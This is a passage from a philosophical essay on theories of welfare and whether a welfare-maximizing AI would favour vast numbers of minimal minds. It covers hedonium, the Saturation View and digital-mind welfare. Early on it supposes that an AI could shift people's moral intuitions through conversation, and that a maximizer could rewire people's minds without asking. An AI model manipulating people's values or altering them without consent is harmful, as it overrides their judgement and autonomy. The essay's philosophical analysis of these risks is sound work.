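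A list also depends on human judgement, because somebody has to write it, and list theorists rely heavily on their reactions to imagined cases. If conversation with an AI can shift those reactions, it can change the list before anyone installs it. Hedonists who rely on introspection may be less exposed, because it seems harder to talk someone out of what they notice when they attend to a pain than out of a view about friendship. But they also need an argument that only pleasure is good, and an AI could influence how convincing people find that argument.

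On a hybrid theory, people benefit from what they enjoy or want only if it is also worthwhile, which limits what the maximizer can gain by rewiring them. If lying on the ground has no worth of its own, making people love it adds nothing to their welfare. Making them love the friends and books they already have would add a great deal, and some people might ask for that. But it would still be rewiring, and a hybrid theory gives the maximizer no reason to ask first unless control over one's own mind is among the worthwhile things.

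## Whether other theories also favour multitudes of minimal minds

A maximizer could produce welfare easily by creating new beings that are easy to satisfy, without rewiring existing ones. It could do this even if its theory of welfare were correct and nobody had tampered with it. The EA Forum's entry on hedonium mentions a broader word, "utilitronium", which can mean matter arranged to produce whatever a utilitarian values, such as satisfied preferences. Other theories of welfare may therefore have their own version of hedonium.

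The resource calculation behind hedonium also works if h measures something other than pleasure. Let w be a being's welfare on any theory, and c the resources it uses. If only total welfare matters, and each copy counts as much as the last, all resources should go to the type of being with the highest w/c, and the theory of welfare only affects which type that is.

In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, who is developing the view with Christian Tarsney, calls this the monoculture problem. He shows that it doesn't depend on adding up welfare. His argument starts with a world of very different people who all have excellent lives, some slightly better than others. Raising everyone to the level of the best-off person would improve this world, because some people would gain and nobody would lose. The improved world has the same number of people at each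 level of welfare as a world of equal size made up of exact copies of the best-off person, so on almost every theory of population ethics the two are equally good. The world of copies is therefore better than the original, varied world.

### The cheapest being that qualifies

A maximizer that followed Mill's ranking of pleasures could build a mind that understands one sonnet and enjoys it for as long as the hardware lasts. Such a mind needs language and some grasp of what the poem is about, so it takes more resources than a mind that only feels bliss. But it doesn't need a childhood, a job or knowledge of any other poem. Mill wanted variety in a good human life, but his ranking gives the maximizer no reason to put that variety into a single mind.

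Satisfying preferences may take even fewer resources. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or wants a particular red button to be pressed at least once. The universe already has more than fourteen stars, so the maximizer needs resources only to create a mind that wants them.

Parfit's Success Theory excludes a mind's preferences about the stars, because they have nothing to do with its own life. But the mind could instead want to press a button itself. If only global preferences count, it needs a view of its life as a whole, and it might want that life to include one button press. Some philosophers also require that a preference be reasonable, or that its owner endorse it or feel some joy when it is satisfied. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could probably meet such conditions. If necessary,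 engineers could give digital minds close analogues of our wishes for love and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality.

Preference theorists also have to put different beings' preferences on one scale. The standard mathematics of choice doesn't supply one, because multiplying all of someone's preference scores by ten doesn't change what they choose. One remedy is to give every being equal weight, for example by scoring its worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. A human being with a good but imperfect life might then score 0.8, while a mind whose only wish has come true would score 1. Shulman and Bostrom point out that methods of this kind can give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind.

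On a list theory, the beings that need the fewest resources might come in pairs. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might reduce to loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history. Two small programs could meet these conditions if they always supported each other, kept a record of their meetings, and each knew that the other liked prime numbers. Each could also know that 7 is prime. If the list simply credits every friendship and every piece of knowledge, billions of these pairs could score higher than any human city. Pairs also need fewer resources than larger groups. A hundred minds who all know one another need 9,900 models of each other, whereas fifty pairs need only a hundred.

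But the best minds may not be small. Shulman and Bostrom mostly expect digital minds to have more of the goods on a list than we do, including deeper friendships and achievements that take increasingly intricate planning. That depends on whether welfare grows faster or more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger. Suppose that a mind of size s uses s units of resources, and that we have 1,000 units.

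| Welfare of a mind of size s | 1,000 minds of size 1 | 10 minds of size 100 | 1 mind of size 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| √s | 1,000 | 100 | 32 |
| s | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| s × √s | 1,000 | 10,000 | 31,623 |

The maximizer should build many tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, and a few giant minds if it grows faster. Minds of about human size would be best only if this relationship happened to change near our own size, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a suspicious coincidence.

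A hybrid theory, on which welfare is enjoyment multiplied by the worth of what one enjoys, may favour larger minds. If both factors grow in proportion to the resources devoted to them, doubling a mind's total resources doubles each factor and quadruples its welfare. This growth would have to stop somewhere, perhaps because there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy a symphony, and the maximizer would then copy whatever mind it had reached. The result might still be a monoculture, but a monoculture of magnificent minds is much less repellent than one of endless button-pressers.

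### Welfare without feeling

Hedonists can say that a tiny artificial mind has no welfare if it feels nothing, but defenders of rival theories may not be able to say this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that there are good reasons to think some existing AI systems have welfare, and that this is more likely on preference and list theories than on hedonism.

Their main example is the language agent, a program that combines a language model with files recording, in ordinary English, what the agent has observed, wants and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. On many accounts of desire, wanting something means being disposed to bring it about, given what one believes. On others, it means having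 an inner representation that affects behaviour in the right way. The party planner seems to have desires on both kinds of account.

Whether language agents could feel pleasure depends on what pleasure is. If it is a distinctive feeling, as Bramble thinks, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that they have it. If it is an attitude, as Feldman thinks, language agents might have it. They more plausibly have some of the goods on a typical objective list. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents can reason and have knowledge, and give the example of Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game *Minecraft*. When Voyager learns to make something, it stores the instructions and uses them to make more complicated things.

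Many philosophers would object that nothing can be good for a being without consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine something that behaves exactly like a human being but has no experiences, and then gains a single, unchanging experience of a white field. If its achievements did it no good before, adding this experience would hardly change that. This is a good argument against the idea that any consciousness at all is enough. It is weaker against a hybrid theorist, because seeing white isn't a way of enjoying an achievement.

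The argument also gives little reason to think that button-pressers have welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that earthworms have beliefs and desires, since there are probably simpler explanations of what earthworms do, and they consider self-driving cars much less like human beings than language agents are. If a being needs fairly complex behaviour before it has any preferences, the simplest being that qualifies will take more resources to run. It may still not take many, since the agents in Smallville ran on GPT-3.5, which newer models overtook long ago. A maximizer could fill a galaxy with agents that plan parties and always succeed. If welfare doesn't require consciousness, this could count as a very good outcome even if nobody in the galaxy felt anything, whereas hedonium would at least feel pleasure.

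### Happy lives or happy moments

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, have debated online whether they should hope that hedonists never control the far future. Critics of hedonism point out that people who look forward to a vast future usually picture happy *lives*, in which people make plans, remember things and know one another. A pleasure maximizer might instead simulate the moment when someone accepts a marriage proposal and repeat it forever, since simulating the courtship would only use up resources.

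A hedonist can answer that pleasure may require consciousness, and consciousness may require memory and plans, so any being that felt pleasure would also have a life. The critics compare this to defending the view that only GDP matters by saying that GDP always rises with welfare. Someone who would stop caring about GDP if it stopped rising with welfare doesn't think GDP fundamentally matters. Likewise, someone who is relieved that bliss requires a life seems to care about the life as well as the bliss.

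One reply in the debate was that utilitarianism is neutral about what welfare is, so a utilitarian who dislikes the loop can adopt a list of goods instead. But a new theory of welfare changes only what the calculation counts as welfare. The critics suspected that a maximizer could also produce satisfied preferences without creating a whole life, as long as it left out any preference to go on living.

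Defenders of utilitarianism also distinguished between valuing welfare for its own sake and valuing individuals, whose welfare matters because it is good for *them*. This is a more humane view of the people who exist, but it doesn't settle which individuals a maximizer should create, since a billion button-pressers would also be a billion individuals. Another reply was that real hedonists are too unsure of their theory to fill the universe with hedonium. That is a reason to worry less about real hedonists, but a maximizer with hedonism as its fixed goal wouldn't share their uncertainty.

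A hedonist could stipulate that pleasure counts only when it occurs within something like a human life, but would then have to explain why. Any good explanation would probably appeal to something valuable about lives other than pleasure. The stipulation might also exclude the pleasures of animals.

### Making repetition count for less

MacAskill's own solution, the Saturation View, makes each further copy of an experience add less value than the one before. In a simplified form, the maximizer's problem changes from maximizing Σ nᵢ·wᵢ to:

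maximize Σ f(nᵢ·wᵢ) subject to Σ nᵢ·cᵢ ≤ R

Here f is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, and it never passes a fixed ceiling. (In the full theory, an experience also reduces the value of adding others that merely resemble it.) MacAskill's toy version uses f(x) = x/(x + 1). Applied to the human lives and minimal minds of the original example, with 1,000 units of resources, it gives these values:

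| World | Total pleasure | Value using f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 minimal minds | 5,000 | 0.9998 |
| 10 human lives | 100 | 0.9901 |
| 9 human lives and 100 minimal minds | 590 | 1.9870 |

The mixed world is the best available, although it contains less than an eighth of the pleasure in the world of minimal minds. Once there are 900 minimal minds, another hundred would add only about 0.00002 to the value, while a first human life would use the same resources and add 0.91. Shifting resources to the neglected type raises the value until a further unit would do roughly as much good in either place.

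MacAskill gives several reasons for thinking that variety has value in itself. A replica of Michelangelo's *David* seems worth less than the original, and the thousandth replica less than the first. We also care about variety within our own lives. If you could live for an extremely long time, you probably wouldn't choose to keep repeating your best moment, even if you were guaranteed never to get bored.

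With a concave f, a maximizer would no longer produce uniform hedonium, but the minds it made could still be minimal. MacAskill leans towards applying f to experiences and other single events rather than whole lives. A maximizer could then make a separate mind for each kind of experience, such as awe or the taste of peaches, using as few resources as possible. It would create whole lives only where they took the fewest resources to produce some kind of experience. Applying f to whole lives would avoid this, but we would then have to help people with unusual lives in preference to people with common ones, even when the people with common lives were worse off and would gain more.

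The shape of f matters too. With the toy function, a million units of one kind of welfare are worth 0.999999. Halving that amount would lower the value by about a millionth, while adding 0.001 units of a new kind of pleasure would raise it by about a thousandth. A comment in Forethought's newsletter raises the same objection for larger populations, which might have to give up perfect bliss so that one person could experience the tiniest new pleasure. MacAskill prefers an f that is almost a straight line until there are astronomical numbers of similar experiences, which would make such trades very rare. But the original calculation almost holds where f is almost straight, so a maximizer with too few resources to get beyond that range would still build a monoculture.

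The view has other problems. If f also applies to suffering, another torture adds almost nothing to the badness of a world that already contains enough similar ones. If it doesn't, a world's goodness is limited but its badness isn't, so a tiny chance of enough suffering can outweigh almost certain bliss. Forethought considers the view's implications for very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. The value of what we create would also depend on whether distant aliens had already had similar experiences, and in an infinite universe they may have had all of them.

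The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that turning a world of copies into a varied one makes some lives worse and none better. *The reified referent* develops his objection, arguing that if there may be nobody who ever experiences the pattern across lives, treating it as valuable in itself amounts to inventing someone who does. MacAskill, in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must also sometimes prefer a world that is better for nobody. He adds that within a single life, we happily accept some moments that are less than the best for the sake of a richer whole.

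The reply about art is unlikely to persuade a utilitarian, who usually denies that art has value apart from its effects on welfare. The comparison with a single life is stronger, but a person can look back on their life, and a galaxy of separate minds may contain nobody who could notice the variety. MacAskill suggests that the boundaries between persons may not matter morally, so that we are all, in a sense, living one life. Utilitarians have often made similar claims, but usually to justify adding up welfare across people, and the Saturation View doesn't simply add welfare up.

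### Whether a copy adds anything

A more drastic remedy is to say that an exact copy adds nothing. Bramble was tempted by a version of this view. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two brains in the same conscious state. On the view he calls Duplication, there are two experiences, while on Unification there is only one, with two physical bases. If Unification is true, a trillion identical blissful minds share a single blissful experience.

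Bostrom rejects Unification because it implies that copying a brain in agony creates no further agony. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere already, so under Unification nothing we did could cause any new pleasure or pain. Unification also implies that your own brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state no other brain has been in, and stop two minutes later.

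Even if Unification were true, it would hardly constrain a maximizer. MacAskill notes that the maximizer could make each mind trivially different, for example by changing the shade of a background object, and each new mind would then count in full. Twenty background dots that can each be black or white allow 1,048,576 versions of the same bliss. Unification is also a claim about experiences, so it doesn't limit any preferences that minds can have without consciousness, such as the separate wishes of two unfeeling minds that each want their own button pressed.

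### Whole lives and real friends

A utilitarian could also raise the standard for having welfare, rather than change how welfare adds up. On Velleman's view, the value of a life depends partly on the order of its events, and a single moment repeated in a loop has almost no such order. A maximizer that accepted this view would have to make beings with memories, hopes and some development. It would still look for the excellently ordered life that used the fewest resources. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than ours, so a full life, from early hardship to contented old age, might take less than a week.

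If a life must have a certain shape to contain any welfare, a mouse's pain may not count, which is the same problem that arose from counting only global preferences. The mouse's pain does count if shape only adds to the value of a life's moments, but then so does the looped bliss, and enough of it may still outweigh the value of lives with a better shape.

Stricter conditions on friendship may do more to keep a theory from favouring multitudes of minimal minds. A reader who replied to MacAskill suggests that a relationship with a clone of yourself is less valuable than one with somebody different. If relationships are part of welfare, a maximizer would need to fill the universe with communities rather than copies of one happy person. It could then copy the same community endlessly, but the reader finds this much easier to accept, and doesn't think that endless copies of an improved Earth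 would obviously be worse than a more varied universe.

The same approach works for other goods. A list theorist could say that knowledge has value only when it helps someone understand something important, which excludes knowing that 7 is prime. But strict conditions also exclude human cases. If friendship has value only when friends understand each other's personalities, that may exclude two toddlers who play together every day, even though their friendship seems good for them.

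List theorists would do better to say that these goods come in degrees, and that their value falls faster than the resources they require. Suppose that a friendship half as deep takes half the resources but is worth only a quarter as much. Two shallow friendships then take the same resources as one deep one but are worth half as much, so the maximizer has no reason to make its friends minimal. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table of mind sizes, where welfare grows faster than resource use. The view can count toddlers' goods without favouring billions of programs that like prime numbers. But it depends on how valuable friendships of different depths are, and list theorists rarely state their lists precisely enough to settle that. The maximizer could also still make copies of the deepest friendship it has the resources to create.

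### Those who would choose hedonium

Some people see no need to avoid favouring multitudes of minimal minds. *Hedonium is AI Alignment* compares our attachment to variety to the mistake of someone who picks a large pile of $1 bills over a smaller but more valuable pile of $100 bills because he is used to judging money by the size of the pile. Suppose you could have ten seconds on a beach, or five there and five by a waterfall, with every second equally good. People tend to prefer the change of scene. The post attributes this to their imagining the change slightly lifting their mood, which would make the second five seconds better than the example allows.

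That is a good warning about thought experiments, and it may explain some of the appeal of variety. The post then tries to prove that the value of a world is the sum of the value of its moments. It argues that a list of the experiences in a scenario describes it completely, so no fact about how they relate to one another could matter. But a complete list also shows how many of the experiences are alike. Someone who values variety can therefore accept that only experiences matter and still deny that the value of a world is the sum of the value of its moments.

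In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism were objectively true. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives two further conditions for a superintelligent AI to make hedonium for that reason alone. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover the moral truth, and discovering it would have to compel the agent to act on it. Häggström doubts that all of this is true. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true but doesn't compel an AI in this way, the AI's designers may be able to choose its values, and they have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best, so to speak, for the universe.

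The same dilemma can arise for theories that don't equate welfare with pleasure. If preference theory were true and welfare still added up without limit, the best universe might contain an enormous number of minds that each wanted only to have a button pressed, and got their wish. Designers who found this absurd would have to decide whether it showed that preference theory was false, that copies count for less, or only that they were bad at imagining what it is like to have a single simple desire and have it satisfied.
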